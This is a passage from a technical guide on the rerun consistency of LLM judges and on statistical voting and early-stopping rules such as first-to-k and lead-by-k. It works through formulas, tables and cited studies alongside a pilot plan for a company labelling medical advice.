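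Ayyagari splits this rate into the share of items whose verdict ever changed and the rate of disagreement on those items. For Gemini, the verdict changed at least once on 12.5% of the comparisons, and 39.6% of the pairs of verdicts on these disagreed. This second rate was similar for all four judges, between 34% and 40%, so they differed mainly in how many items changed. In the company's table, the verdict changed on two of the five replies, and half of the pairs on those two disagreed, giving the overall rate of 20%. The share of changing items grows with the number of calls, so it is comparable only between pilots that repeat each item the same number of times.

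### Why the average is not enough

Two judges can have the same pairwise agreement and need different remedies. Judge A returns the more common label with probability 0.8 on every reply, so two calls agree 68% of the time, as they would on the headache reply. Judge B always returns the same label on 36% of replies and chooses between two labels with equal probability on the other 64%, so two calls also agree 68% of the time (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68).

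| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Two calls agree | 68% | 68% |
| Three calls all agree | 52% | 52% |
| Ten calls all agree | 11% | 36% |
| Ten calls split five to five | 3% | 16% |
| Two separate majorities of three agree | 81% | 68% |
| Two separate majorities of nine agree | 96% | 68% |

Voting raises judge A's rerun agreement on every reply. It doesn't help judge B, which already gives the same verdict every time on 36% of the replies and is equally likely to give either verdict on the other 64%. A company that saw only the 68% overall rerun agreement might pay for nine calls per reply without getting more consistent verdicts.

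The table also shows why three repeats per item are too few. With two labels, the chance that two calls agree determines the chance that three all agree, so the latter is the same for both judges. Differences first appear with four calls and become clear with ten. The pilot should therefore report how many items split ten to nothing, nine to one and so on, as well as the average. Yagubyan's judges fall between A and B, with an average flip rate of 2.9% on 14 of the questions and 23.6% on the other 15.

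### What two calls with known answers reveal

Agreement between reruns shows whether voting makes the labels more consistent. To find out whether voting also makes them more accurate, the company needs reference labels for the sample. Liu (2026) shows in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* that two calls per labelled item are enough to bound the accuracy gain from voting.

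Let q be the chance that one call is right on a given item. A majority of three is right with probability 3q² − 2q³. The accuracy of single calls gives the average of q over all items, and the share of items on which both calls are right gives the average of q². Two calls do not give the average of q³, but the other two averages restrict it to a narrow range. If a is the share of items with both calls right, d the share with exactly one right and w the share with both wrong, the accuracy of a three-call majority lies between

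a + d² / (d + 2w) and a + 2ad / (2a + d)

while the accuracy of one call is a + d/2. Consider two possible results on 200 labelled replies:

| | Both right | One right | Both wrong | One call | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge C | 140 | 44 | 16 | 81% | 82.7% to 89.0% |
| Judge D | 152 | 20 | 28 | 81% | 78.6% to 85.4% |

Both judges are right 81% of the time, but if these shares held for all replies, only judge C would be certain to gain from a vote. The lower limit exceeds the accuracy of one call exactly when d is greater than 2w, that is, when pairs with one right answer are more than twice as common as pairs with none. Liu also proves that three votes can change accuracy by at most half the rate at which two calls disagree. For judge D, that limit is five percentage points in either direction.

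The limits apply to the true shares, which a sample only estimates. For judge C, d exceeds 2w by 0.06, but with 200 replies the standard error of that difference is about 0.05. The company would need roughly 600 labelled replies to be confident that voting helps. The ceiling is easier to use on a small sample, because voting can barely improve a judge that almost never disagrees with itself.

Liu tested the method with three small open models on thousands of yes-or-no questions, such as whether two questions are duplicates. In two settings chosen in advance, the two-call data guaranteed gains of at least 0.70 and 0.72 percentage points at 95% confidence. A third call on 1,024 examples in each setting gave actual gains of 3.2 and 4.7 points, well above the guaranteed minimums. For Qwen2.5-7B at temperature 0.2, two calls disagreed on only about 0.6% of examples, which limited the possible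 gain to less than half a point.

Comparing judges by single-call accuracy can also lead to choosing the wrong one. On one of the tasks, with one call, Phi-4-mini at temperature 2.0 was 0.86 points less accurate than Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 0.2, but after five votes it was 1.04 points more accurate. The company should therefore compare candidate judges at the number of votes it plans to use.

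### Forecasting whether a vote beats one call

With more than two calls per item, the company can estimate the accuracy of a vote rather than only put bounds on it. Suppose seven of ten recorded verdicts on a reply match its reference label. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten, and in 98 of them at least two verdicts are right, so a three-call majority would be right about 82% of the time on this reply. Averaging this figure over all replies gives the estimated accuracy of the vote. The company can test other rules on the same records, including first-to-k voting, by drawing the stored votes in random order until the rule stops. Without reference labels, it can still forecast cost and how often a rerun would give the same result, but not accuracy.

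In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested a forecast of this kind on two judges, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B, which picked the better of two answers. Each vote combined four calls, using two differently worded prompts, each with the answers in both orders. The researchers recorded calls on 40 items with known answers and averaged the accuracy of every such vote they could form from those calls. They then chose either voting or a single call for each of eight combinations of judge, temperature and tie rule, and tested both methods on 120 new items.

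The chosen strategy was more accurate in all eight cases. In five cases picked beforehand, it beat the alternative by an average of 5.9 percentage points. An earlier test had found clear differences in those five, so the average gain elsewhere is likely to be smaller. Over all eight cases, following the forecast was 3.4 points better than always voting, but only 0.9 points better than always making one call.

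Voting often did worse than a single call because of ties. One tie rule treated a two-to-two split as no decision, which counted against accuracy. Under this rule, voting with Qwen at temperature 1 reduced wrong decisions by 12.8 points but increased cases without a decision by 16.2. When a coin flip settled the ties instead, voting beat a single call by 5.4 points. Most ties came from a preference for position. In 905 of the 929 ties at temperature zero, Qwen had picked the answer shown first on all four calls. A yes-or-no judge with an odd number of valid votes avoids ties, so the company should expect fewer losses of this kind.

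The forecast does not need many calls. With eight development calls per item on 200 items, the chosen strategy was on average 0.19 points less accurate than the better strategy. Grouping the same calls into votes and scoring them once, rather than averaging over all possible groupings, gave a loss of 0.28 points.

### A pilot plan

A reasonable pilot uses 200 replies and ten calls each, or 2,000 calls. *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* gives a formula for dividing a fixed number of calls among replies, which would split 2,000 calls into about 28 replies with 71 calls each. That split guards against the worst-case bias in the flip rate. Pairwise agreement does not have this bias, so a company that uses it gets a more precise estimate by testing more replies. For judge B, the standard error of pairwise agreement would be about 4.5 percentage points with 28 replies and 1.7 points with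 200.

1. Draw 200 replies at random from recent logs and have people label them without seeing the judge's verdicts.
2. Send each reply to the judge ten times with the prompt, settings and parser planned for use, and with caching off. Make five of the calls on one day and five on another, in shuffled order, so that the results do not depend on the state of the server at one moment.
3. Calculate pairwise agreement, the flip rate and alpha, and count the replies at each split from ten to nothing to five to five.
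4. Make 40 new calls on each reply that split seven to three or closer. If there are 20 of these, this takes 800 calls. Use only the new calls to estimate p, because the first ten were the reason for selecting the reply. At least 27 of the 40 must agree before the company can rule out an even split at the 5% level.
5. Send 50 of the replies five times with each of two reworded prompts, which takes another 500 calls.
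6. Replay the candidate voting rules on the ten stored verdicts for each reply, and compare their accuracy, rerun agreement and cost with those of a single call.

The reworded prompts test for sensitivity to wording, which can increase even as identical calls agree more often. When Feng and colleagues lowered Qwen's temperature from 1 to 0, the chance that two identical calls disagreed fell from 35% to 0.6%, but their measure of sensitivity to wording rose almost fivefold. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that when error estimates ignore prompt wording and the choice of judge, nominal 95% confidence intervals contain the true value less often as the amount of data grows.

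A company with a smaller budget should keep the 200 replies but make only five calls for each, the minimum that Ayyagari recommends. Norman and colleagues accept three, but three calls are too few to distinguish judge A from judge B. The full plan of 3,300 calls is cheap for short texts. Ayyagari's two pilots used 3,700 judge calls and cost about $33 in total.

If medical advice is rare, a random sample will contain too little of it. When 3% of replies contain medical advice, a sample of 200 will include about six of them. The company can run the judge once over a few thousand more replies and add 50 that received a yes to the pilot. It should report the results for these 50 separately, since they would distort the averages for the random sample. They also exclude any medical advice that the judge missed on that single call.

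## Stopping when one label has k votes

First-to-k voting avoids the calls that a fixed-size vote makes after its outcome is certain. It collects verdicts one at a time until some label has k of them:

```
first_to_k(item, k, cap):
    set votes to 0 for every label
    repeat at most cap times:
        verdict = a new call to the judge on item
        if verdict is a valid label:
            votes[verdict] = votes[verdict] + 1
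            if votes[verdict] equals k:
                return verdict
    return "undecided"
```

The cap limits the total number of calls, which matters only when some calls return no usable verdict. Until the discussion of invalid outputs below, assume that every call returns a valid label and that the cap is too high to have any effect. With k = 3, three possible runs on a yes-or-no criterion look like this:

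| Verdicts in order | Calls | Final votes (yes to no) | Label returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 3 | 3 to 0 | yes |
| yes, no, yes, yes | 4 | 3 to 1 | yes |
| no, yes, yes, no, no | 5 | 2 to 3 | no |

One call on the headache reply returns yes with probability 0.8, so three straight yes votes have probability 0.512. The vote can also end in the label that the judge returns less often, as in the bottom row, but that run has a probability of only about 0.005.

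### The same label as a majority of 2k − 1 calls

With two labels, first-to-k returns exactly the label that a majority vote over 2k − 1 calls would return on the same sequence of verdicts. Take k = 3, which corresponds to five calls. Once yes has three votes, at most two of the five can be no, so the remaining calls cannot change the winner. The general proof has two steps:

1. Some label reaches k votes by call 2k − 1. If neither label had, each would have at most k − 1 votes, and together they would account for only 2k − 2 calls.
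2. The label that reaches k votes has the majority. At most k − 1 of the 2k − 1 calls are left for the other label, whatever the remaining verdicts turn out to be.

The proof depends only on vote counts, so it holds even when the calls are correlated or the judge is biased. First-to-2 makes the same mistakes as a majority of three, and first-to-3 the same mistakes as a majority of five. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* reports that, on coding requirements that a single call usually got wrong, the judge was right 10.5% of the time with one vote, 6.5% with three and 4.4% with five. First-to-k would have used fewer calls on those requirements but got no more of them right than the full majority vote.

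Statisticians call this kind of early stopping curtailed sampling. For example, a factory inspector who rejects a batch if a sample of 100 items contains five defective ones can stop at the fifth defective item. *A Stopped Negative Binomial Distribution* (DeVeaux, Kane and Zelterman, 2015) derives how many trials it takes to see either s successes or t failures, a question that comes from early-stage clinical trials. The rule of stopping when one category reaches a set count also works for any number of categories. *Truncated Selection Procedures for the Most Probable Event* (Chen, 1992) credits this rule to a 1966 paper by Cacoullos and Sobel, who called their procedure inverse sampling.

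*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "first-to-k". Its system used GPT-4.1-mini to solve the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, by voting on every move. The main rule was first-to-ahead-by-k, which requires a lead of k votes, but the paper reports that plain first-to-k also solved the puzzle without an error. This is weak evidence about judges, because each puzzle move had one right answer and the model rarely missed it.

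*CLEV* (2025) applies a similar pattern to judging. Two judge models assess an answer and a third arbitrates if they disagree, so the result is a first-to-2 vote among different models. The formulas below do not cover this, because they assume every call on an item has the same vote probability.

### Accuracy and number of calls

Let p be the chance that one call returns the modal label, so that p is at least 0.5 with two labels, and assume that the calls are independent. For a run to end at call n with the modal label, that label must win call n and exactly k − 1 of the n − 1 calls before it. Those earlier votes can fall in C(n − 1, k − 1) different orders, which gives

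P(stop at call n with the modal label) = C(n − 1, k − 1) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k)

The run can end anywhere from call k to call 2k − 1. Adding up these cases gives A, the chance that the whole procedure returns the modal label:

A = Σ_{n=k}^{2k−1} C(n − 1, k − 1) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k)

A run can also end at call n with the other label, and exchanging p and 1 − p gives the probability of that. The number of calls, N, therefore has the distribution

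P(N = n) = C(n − 1, k − 1) [p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) + (1 − p)^k p^(n−k)]

For the headache reply with k = 3, the accuracy A is 0.512 + 0.307 + 0.123 = 0.942. The run takes three calls with probability 0.52, four with probability 0.33 and five with probability 0.15, an average of 3.63. A majority vote over five calls has the same accuracy, so first-to-3 uses 27% fewer calls on average without losing accuracy.

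The average number of calls has a simple formula when k is small. With s = p(1 − p), it is 2 + 2s for k = 2 and 3 + 3s + 6s² for k = 3. Both averages are largest when p = 0.5, where they equal 2.5 and 4.125.

Engineers faced the same problem in networks of volunteers' computers, where several machines repeat each job because any one of them may return a wrong result. *Smart Redundancy for Distributed Computation* (Brun, Edwards and colleagues, 2011) works through an example with machines that are right 70% of the time. A majority vote of 19 machines is right 97% of the time. Stopping once ten results match is just as accurate and takes 14.2 jobs on average instead of 19.

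The thresholds for the two labels do not have to match. If missing a case of medical advice is worse than a false alarm, the company could stop at two yes votes or four no votes. By the same counting argument, this gives the same label as making five calls and choosing yes if at least two return yes. On a reply where one call returns yes with probability 0.4, this rule returns yes 66% of the time, compared with 32% for first-to-3. The rule is no longer designed to return the modal label, and the company should say so when it reports the results.

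### Rerun agreement

Two independent runs of the procedure agree if both return the modal label, which has probability A², or if both return the other one, which has probability (1 − A)². Rerun agreement on the item is therefore

R = A² + (1 − A)²

The table gives the results for three values of p. Its last column shows how often the procedure's label would match one new call to the judge.

| p | k | Returns modal label (A) | Average calls | Rerun agreement (R) | Agreement with one new call |
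|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.600 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.648 | 2.48 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 0.683 | 4.07 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.800 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.896 | 2.32 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 0.942 | 3.63 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.950 | 1.00 | 0.905 | 0.905 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 0.993 | 2.10 | 0.986 | 0.943 |
| 0.95 | 3 | 0.999 | 3.16 | 0.998 | 0.949 |

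At p = 0.95, moving from one call to first-to-2 removes most of the disagreement between runs and adds about one call. At p = 0.6, moving from one call to first-to-3 quadruples the number of calls but raises agreement between runs by only five percentage points.

A company might check its first-to-3 labels by sending each reply to the judge once more. This check makes the procedure look less stable than it is. The new call matches the procedure's label with probability

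Ap + (1 − A)(1 − p) = p − (1 − A)(2p − 1)

Because p is at least 0.5, the amount subtracted is never negative, so the agreement cannot exceed p. For the headache reply, this agreement is 77% with k = 3 and stays below 80% for any k, even as rerun agreement approaches 100%. The company has to run the full procedure twice to measure rerun agreement.

### Three or more labels

If the judge can also return "unclear" as a third label, the maximum number of calls for k = 3 rises from five to seven. In general, each of m labels can collect k − 1 votes without winning, so a run can last up to m(k − 1) + 1 calls. Chen gives the same bound for a related rule that can also stop when one label has a large enough lead. A run still cannot end in a tie, because each call adds a vote to only one label.

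However, first-to-k voting no longer matches a vote over a fixed number of calls. Suppose the verdicts arrive in the order yes, no, yes, no, yes, no, no. First-to-3 stops at the fifth call and returns yes. A plurality vote, which returns the label with the most votes, would return no by four to three over all seven calls. A plurality vote over five calls can also differ from first-to-3. If the five calls return two yes, two no and one unclear, the plurality vote ties, but first-to-3 continues to a sixth call.

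The probability of each result also changes. Suppose one call returns yes with probability 0.5, no with 0.3 and unclear with 0.2. First-to-2 voting then returns yes with probability 0.59, no with 0.27 and unclear with 0.14, and takes 2.8 calls on average. Rerun agreement is the sum of the squares of these probabilities, 0.44, compared with 0.38 for a single call. The two-label formula would give 0.52, because it treats no and unclear as the same result.

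A company that needs the result of a fixed-budget plurality vote can still stop early by using the test in *From Discovery to Decision* (Li and Li, 2026), which ends the vote once the leader would win even if every remaining call went to its nearest rival. With two labels and a budget of 2k − 1 calls, this is the same as first-to-k. With a budget of 16 calls, the test saved 28% of the calls on multiple-choice questions and 30% on grade-school maths problems, without changing any answer, right or wrong. Li and Li also prove that no test can save more than half of the budget if it must preserve the result for every possible continuation.

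### Making calls in parallel

Making calls one at a time is slow, especially if the judge writes long reasoning. The company can instead launch *k* calls at once, since every run needs at least *k*, and wait for all of them. If no label has *k* votes yet and the leading label has *a*, the next batch contains *k* − *a* calls. Brun and colleagues call this progressive redundancy.

Batching uses no more calls than making them one at a time, because no label can reach k votes before the last call in a batch. Each batch has k − a calls, where a is the leading label's current vote count, and every other label needs at least that many more votes to win. On yes-or-no items with k = 3, the first batch has three calls and any later batch has one. For the headache reply, 52% of runs finish after the first batch, and none needs more than three batches.

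This also suits services that process large jobs overnight. To label 10,000 replies that all have p = 0.8, the company would submit 30,000 calls, then about 4,800 for the replies still undecided, then about 1,540 for those undecided after that.

*EMS* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar procedure with nine different models on questions from five benchmarks. It called five models at once, then added one at a time until no other answer could catch up with the leading one. This used an average of 5.84 models per question and matched the 87.01% average accuracy of a vote of all nine. The system also called the models with the best record on similar questions first, so the saving does not come from early stopping alone. Adding models one by one can be slower than necessary. If the first five of nine votes split three to two, one more vote cannot settle the result, so the next two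 calls could run at the same time.

Stopping early saves less time when calls run in parallel. Li and Li found that their stopping test saved 26% to 37% of the total request time when calls ran one after another, but 10% to 22% when they ran in groups of four. Launching all 16 calls at once was faster still, though it used the whole budget.

#### Why the fastest calls should not decide

Launching many calls at once and returning the first label to reach k votes favours labels that need less explanation, because calls with shorter reasoning usually finish sooner.

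Suppose the judge labels a reply yes with probability 0.3 and no with probability 0.7. It reaches yes quickly, based on the name of a drug, but reaches no only after a longer discussion of the user's case. The company launches ten calls at once and stops when three verdicts match. If every yes finishes before every no, the procedure returns yes whenever at least three of the ten calls are yes, which happens 62% of the time. If the calls finished in random order, it would return yes only 16% of the time.

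The company can prevent this by numbering the calls when it launches them and counting the votes in that order. A call that finishes early is then not counted until all the calls before it have returned. For a yes-or-no criterion, launching exactly 2k − 1 calls is also safe if all of them would return valid verdicts, because only one label can reach k votes, whatever order the calls finish in. A time limit can bring the bias back because it discards the slowest calls.

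### Invalid outputs, caps and records

An invalid output uses a call without adding a vote. If a share v of calls returns a valid verdict, and failures are equally common for both labels, the average number of calls is the earlier figure divided by v. At the 24% failure rate of one judge in Ayyagari's pilot, first-to-3 at p = 0.8 would take 4.8 calls instead of 3.6. First-to-k handles a few failures better than a fixed vote of five, which can end in a two-to-two tie if one call fails.

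Meyerson and colleagues argue for discarding malformed outputs instead of repairing them because, in their puzzle, format errors often accompanied confused reasoning. The error rate also rose from roughly 0.1% to around 10% once a response passed about 700 tokens, so they set a limit of 750 tokens. Discarding malformed outputs reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

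When a judge applies a disputed criterion, however, its longest responses may be the ones that weigh the sentence about ulcers against the advice to see a doctor. Before discarding long responses, the company should use the pilot's reference labels to check that they are less accurate than short ones and do not favour one label.

The cap should leave room for invalid outputs. With k = 3, two labels and 5% of calls invalid, a cap of eight leaves fewer than two runs in 10,000 undecided. If 24% of calls are invalid, the same cap leaves about 2.5% of runs undecided at p = 0.8 and 4.7% at p = 0.5, the worst case. Fixing the output format would then be better than raising the cap. A cap below 2k − 1 leaves some items undecided even when every output is valid. With k = 3 and a cap of four, 15% of runs at p = 0.8 and 35% at p = 0.6 end in a two-to-two split.

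When a run reaches the cap, the program should return "undecided" and pass the item to a person. Returning the current leader would mix labels that won three votes with labels that won two or one, and users of the data couldn't tell them apart.

All the calls in a run should use the same settings. Meyerson and colleagues made the first call for each move at temperature zero and the rest at 0.1, so that the vote would include the model's best guess. This can skew the result if the verdict at temperature zero is unusual. In the earlier example of nine possible openings, the temperature-zero verdict is no. A first-to-3 run that began with that verdict would return yes 82% of the time, compared with 94% if the first call were sampled like the others.

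For each item, the company should log:

- k, the cap, the set of labels, and the versions of the model, prompt, settings and parser
- every call in launch order, with its start and finish times and its length
- the full output of each call, the verdict extracted from it, or the reason it was invalid
- the final vote count, the label returned, and whether the run reached the cap
- any verdicts that arrived after the run had ended, marked as unused

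The start and finish times let the company check whether one label tends to arrive sooner. The vote counts show how close each result was, but the share of votes each label received is a biased estimate of p because voting always stops on a vote for the winner. A run that ends three to nothing may also have stopped before a less common reading of the criterion appeared.

### Choosing k

The company can choose k by setting a target for rerun agreement. To reach a target R on one item, the chance of returning the modal label must be at least

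A = (1 + √(2R − 1)) / 2

which is 0.947 for a target of 0.90 and 0.974 for a target of 0.95. The smallest k that achieves this depends heavily on p:

| p | k for 0.90 | Average calls | k for 0.95 | Average calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 2.2 | 3 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 4.9 | 5 | 6.2 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 11.3 | 12 | 17.1 |
| 0.6 | 33 | 54.7 | 47 | 78.1 |

The number of calls needed rises steeply as p approaches 0.5 because the modal label's expected lead after n calls is n(2p − 1), while the random variation in that lead grows only with the square root of n. For a given level of certainty, the number of calls is therefore roughly proportional to 1/(2p − 1)², so halving the distance between p and 0.5 roughly quadruples it.

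The company does not know p for each reply, and it usually wants to meet the target on average over all its replies. The pilot gives an estimate. With ten verdicts on each reply, the company can divide them at random into two separate runs and see how often the runs would agree. The result depends only on how the ten verdicts split:

| Split of ten verdicts | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
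| 10 to 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 to 2 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 7 to 3 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| 6 to 4 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| 5 to 5 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

These values are crude for any one reply. A five-to-five split, for example, scores zero for k = 3 because, however the company divides the ten verdicts into two groups of five, one group has a yes majority and the other a no majority. But the averages over a random sample of replies are unbiased estimates of rerun agreement. Ten verdicts allow tests only up to k = 3, where each of the two runs may need five verdicts. Testing k = 5 in this way would take 18 verdicts per reply.

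Suppose that 150 of the pilot's 200 replies split ten to nothing, 16 split nine to one, 10 split eight to two, and 8 each split seven to three, six to four and five to five. Estimated rerun agreement is 90.4% with one call, 92.9% with first-to-2 and 93.2% with first-to-3. These use an average of 1, 2.1 and 3.2 calls per reply. If the target is 92%, k = 2 meets it in this sample, though the margin is smaller than the sampling error. Over 10,000 replies, moving from k = 2 to k = 3 would take about 11,000 more calls and prevent about 36 labels from changing on a rerun.

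A larger k spends the most per item on borderline replies, because the losing label collects more votes before the run ends. Suppose that 8,500 of the 10,000 replies have p = 0.99, 1,000 have p = 0.8 and 500 have p = 0.55:

| | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average calls at p = 0.99 | 2.02 | 3.03 | 5.05 |
| Average calls at p = 0.8 | 2.32 | 3.63 | 6.20 |
| Average calls at p = 0.55 | 2.50 | 4.11 | 7.49 |
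| Total calls | 20,700 | 31,400 | 52,900 |
| Labels expected to change on a rerun | 436 | 351 | 274 |

With k = 5, a borderline reply takes about two and a half more calls than a clear one, but borderline replies still account for 235 of the 274 labels that would change, only slightly fewer than the 244 with k = 2. Most of the extra calls go to the clear replies, because there are so many of them and each needs at least k calls. Raising average rerun agreement to 98% would take k = 18 and about 192,000 calls.

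In a case like this, the company would do better to keep k at 2 or 3 and use the savings to review the close results. With k = 3, about 340 of the 10,000 runs would end three to two, and just over half of those would be for the 500 borderline replies. A person could read all 340, along with the reasoning behind the votes on each side.

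## Other rules for deciding when to stop sampling

First-to-3 voting stops at both 3–0 and 3–2, although 3–0 is much stronger evidence about the modal label. Other rules also consider the votes for other labels when deciding whether to stop, so they can stop sooner on clear items and continue longer on close ones. These rules differ in their stopping conditions and in what they guarantee about the label.

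### Waiting for a lead of k votes

First-to-ahead-by-k voting stops when one label leads every other label by k votes. With k = 2, a run ends after two calls if the verdicts are yes, yes, and after four if they are yes, no, yes, yes.

Suppose the company knows that the judge returns its modal label with probability 0.8, but not whether that label is yes or no. Each yes vote then multiplies the odds in favour of yes by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each no vote divides them by 4. Opposite votes cancel, so only the lead matters. A count of two to nothing and a count of ten to eight both give odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.941. In general, with two labels, the rule returns the modal label with probability

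A = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

and takes k(2A − 1)/(2p − 1) calls on average, or k² calls when p is exactly 0.5. Meyerson and colleagues take both formulas from the gambler's ruin problem, in which a gambler bets one unit at a time until one side has won everything.

The rule is a case of the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Wald's test stops when the data favour one of two hypotheses by a fixed ratio, and no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. This explains why first-to-ahead-by-k is cheaper than first-to-k at similar accuracy:

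| p | First-to-3: returns modal label | Average calls | Lead of 2: returns modal label | Average calls | Lead of 3: returns modal label | Average calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.683 | 4.07 | 0.692 | 3.85 | 0.771 | 8.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.942 | 3.63 | 0.941 | 2.94 | 0.985 | 4.85 |
| 0.95 | 0.999 | 3.16 | 0.997 | 2.21 | 0.9999 | 3.33 |

For the headache reply, stopping at a lead of two takes 2.94 calls on average, compared with 3.63 for first-to-3, and the accuracy is nearly the same. The difference in calls grows with stricter targets. At p = 0.6, reaching a rerun agreement of 0.95 takes about 43 calls on average with a lead of nine, but 78 with first-to-47.

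The drawback is that the number of calls in a run has no upper limit. With two labels, first-to-3 always ends by the fifth call, but at p = 0.8, 10% of runs that wait for a lead of two need six or more calls. The company should therefore set a cap. A cap of ten calls leaves 0.3% of runs undecided at p = 0.8 and 3.1% at p = 0.5. Making the calls two at a time wastes none, because with two labels a lead of two can appear only after an even number of votes.

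Meyerson and colleagues used this rule in MAKER, their system for the million-move Towers of Hanoi puzzle. One wrong move would have spoiled the solution, and at an error rate of one in 1,000, one call per move would have produced about a thousand wrong moves. They estimated the error rate on a sample of moves and calculated that a lead of three votes would be enough. After the first three votes, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially, but one move took 18 rounds of sampling.

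They calculate that the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of decisions. If every reply had p = 0.8, a lead of nine would give the company at least a 90% chance that all 10,000 labels were modal, at about 15 calls per reply. A million replies would need a lead of twelve and about 20 calls each. But p varies among real replies, and a lead calculated from the average p is too small for replies whose p is near 0.5.

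### Calculating confidence from the votes

Without knowing p, the company cannot tell how much evidence a lead of two provides. Adaptive-Consistency, which Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, proposed for reasoning and coding problems, estimates this from the votes themselves. It initially treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If the leading label has a votes and the runner-up has b, the probability that the leader is the more common of the two is

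∫ from 0.5 to 1 of q^a (1 − q)^b dq / ∫ from 0 to 1 of q^a (1 − q)^b dq

The rule stops when this probability passes a threshold, usually 0.95. The calculation uses a Beta distribution, which describes how likely each value of p is after the votes so far. At three votes to none, the probability is 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.94, so sampling continues. At four to none it is 1 − 0.5⁵ = 0.97, and the run ends. Each vote for the runner-up raises the number that the leader needs:

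| Votes for the runner-up | Votes the leader needs | Probability at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.969 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.965 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.967 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.954 |

On the headache reply, 41% of runs stop after four calls and 74% within ten.

Aggarwal and colleagues tested the rule on 17 datasets with three models. It used 3.3 times fewer samples on average than a fixed vote, and up to 7.9 times fewer, while average accuracy fell by less than 0.1%. However, the fixed vote used 40 samples on the reasoning tasks and more on the coding tasks. The rule never stops before the fourth sample, so a company that would otherwise make five calls per reply would save at most one.

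The threshold of 0.95 also does not limit errors to 5%. The rule checks the votes after every call, so an unlucky streak at any point can end the run. On a reply with p = 0.55, the rule has already returned the less common label in 9% of runs by the seventeenth call. On clearer replies, it errs much less often than the threshold suggests, but it makes extra calls to do so.

### Stopping at a unanimous window

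*Escape Sky-high Cost* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes Early-Stopping Self-Consistency, a rule that needs no probability calculations. It divides the sampling budget into windows of, say, five answers. If all the answers in a window match, the rule stops and returns that answer. If no window is unanimous, it returns the most common answer across all the windows.

Their example is a problem about a robe that takes two bolts of blue fibre and half as much white. The first window of five contains the answers 3, 2, 3, 3 and 4, so sampling continues. All five answers in the second window are 3, so sampling stops after ten calls instead of the planned 20.

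With windows of five and a limit of 40 samples, GPT-4 used an average of 7.98 samples per question on GSM8K, the grade-school maths test, with no change in accuracy. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, it used 42.4 of 64 samples with windows of eight. Weaker models needed more samples because their answers varied more. Llama 2 7B used 62.5 of 64 on MATH.

The rule restarts its count with each window, which makes it inefficient for a judge with two labels. Without a budget limit, windows of w calls and a lead of w votes both return the modal label with probability p^w / (p^w + (1 − p)^w). The windows take w / (p^w + (1 − p)^w) calls on average. For the headache reply, windows of three take 5.8 calls and a lead of three takes 4.8. At w = 5 the figures are 15.2 and 8.3. The advantage of windows is speed, because the calls in each one can run in parallel.

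Li and colleagues use a normal approximation to estimate that the risk of a unanimous window of eight contradicting the full vote is at most 0.2%. The exact risk is higher for a close item. A label with a probability just under one half fills a window of eight about 0.4% of the time, and over the eight windows of a 64-call budget the risk is about 3%. Close items were evidently uncommon in their tests, since the early result matched the full vote on at least 99.1% of questions.

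### Stopping when the remaining calls cannot change the winner

A plurality certificate is the early-stopping test for fixed-budget votes that Li and Li and the nine-model EMS system use. Liu and colleagues, who built EMS, state its condition as

leader's votes > runner-up's votes + calls remaining

With a budget of nine calls, sampling can stop at a count of five to one, because the runner-up would reach only four votes even with all three remaining calls. At four to one, sampling continues because the runner-up could still win by five to four.

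The condition involves no probabilities, so it holds for any number of labels and even when calls are correlated, as Li and Li show, provided that the program never changes votes already counted. It also holds when some of the remaining calls return no valid verdict. If the leader would win a tie under the company's tie rule, the run can stop when the lead equals the number of remaining calls.

This certainty limits the savings. With a large budget B and a gap g between the probabilities of the two most common labels, the lead after n calls is about ng, which exceeds the remaining B − n calls once n passes B/(1 + g). Stopping then saves a share g/(1 + g) of the budget. For the headache reply, g is 0.6 and the saving is 37.5%. At p = 0.6 the saving is only 17%.

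Waiting for the certificate can mean making calls that are very unlikely to change the winner. Suppose the count is four to one with four calls left. The runner-up can win only by taking all four, which happens 0.16% of the time if p is 0.8 for the leader. A company could stop there if it trusted its estimate of p, but such estimates are often poor. Li and Li studied 16-call votes in which the correct answer was not winning at the halfway point. They used 16 separate calls per question to forecast whether it would win in the end. The forecasts were accurate on average, but where the predicted chance was at least 50%, the correct answer won 11.9 percentage points less often than predicted.

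### Using past votes to set the required lead

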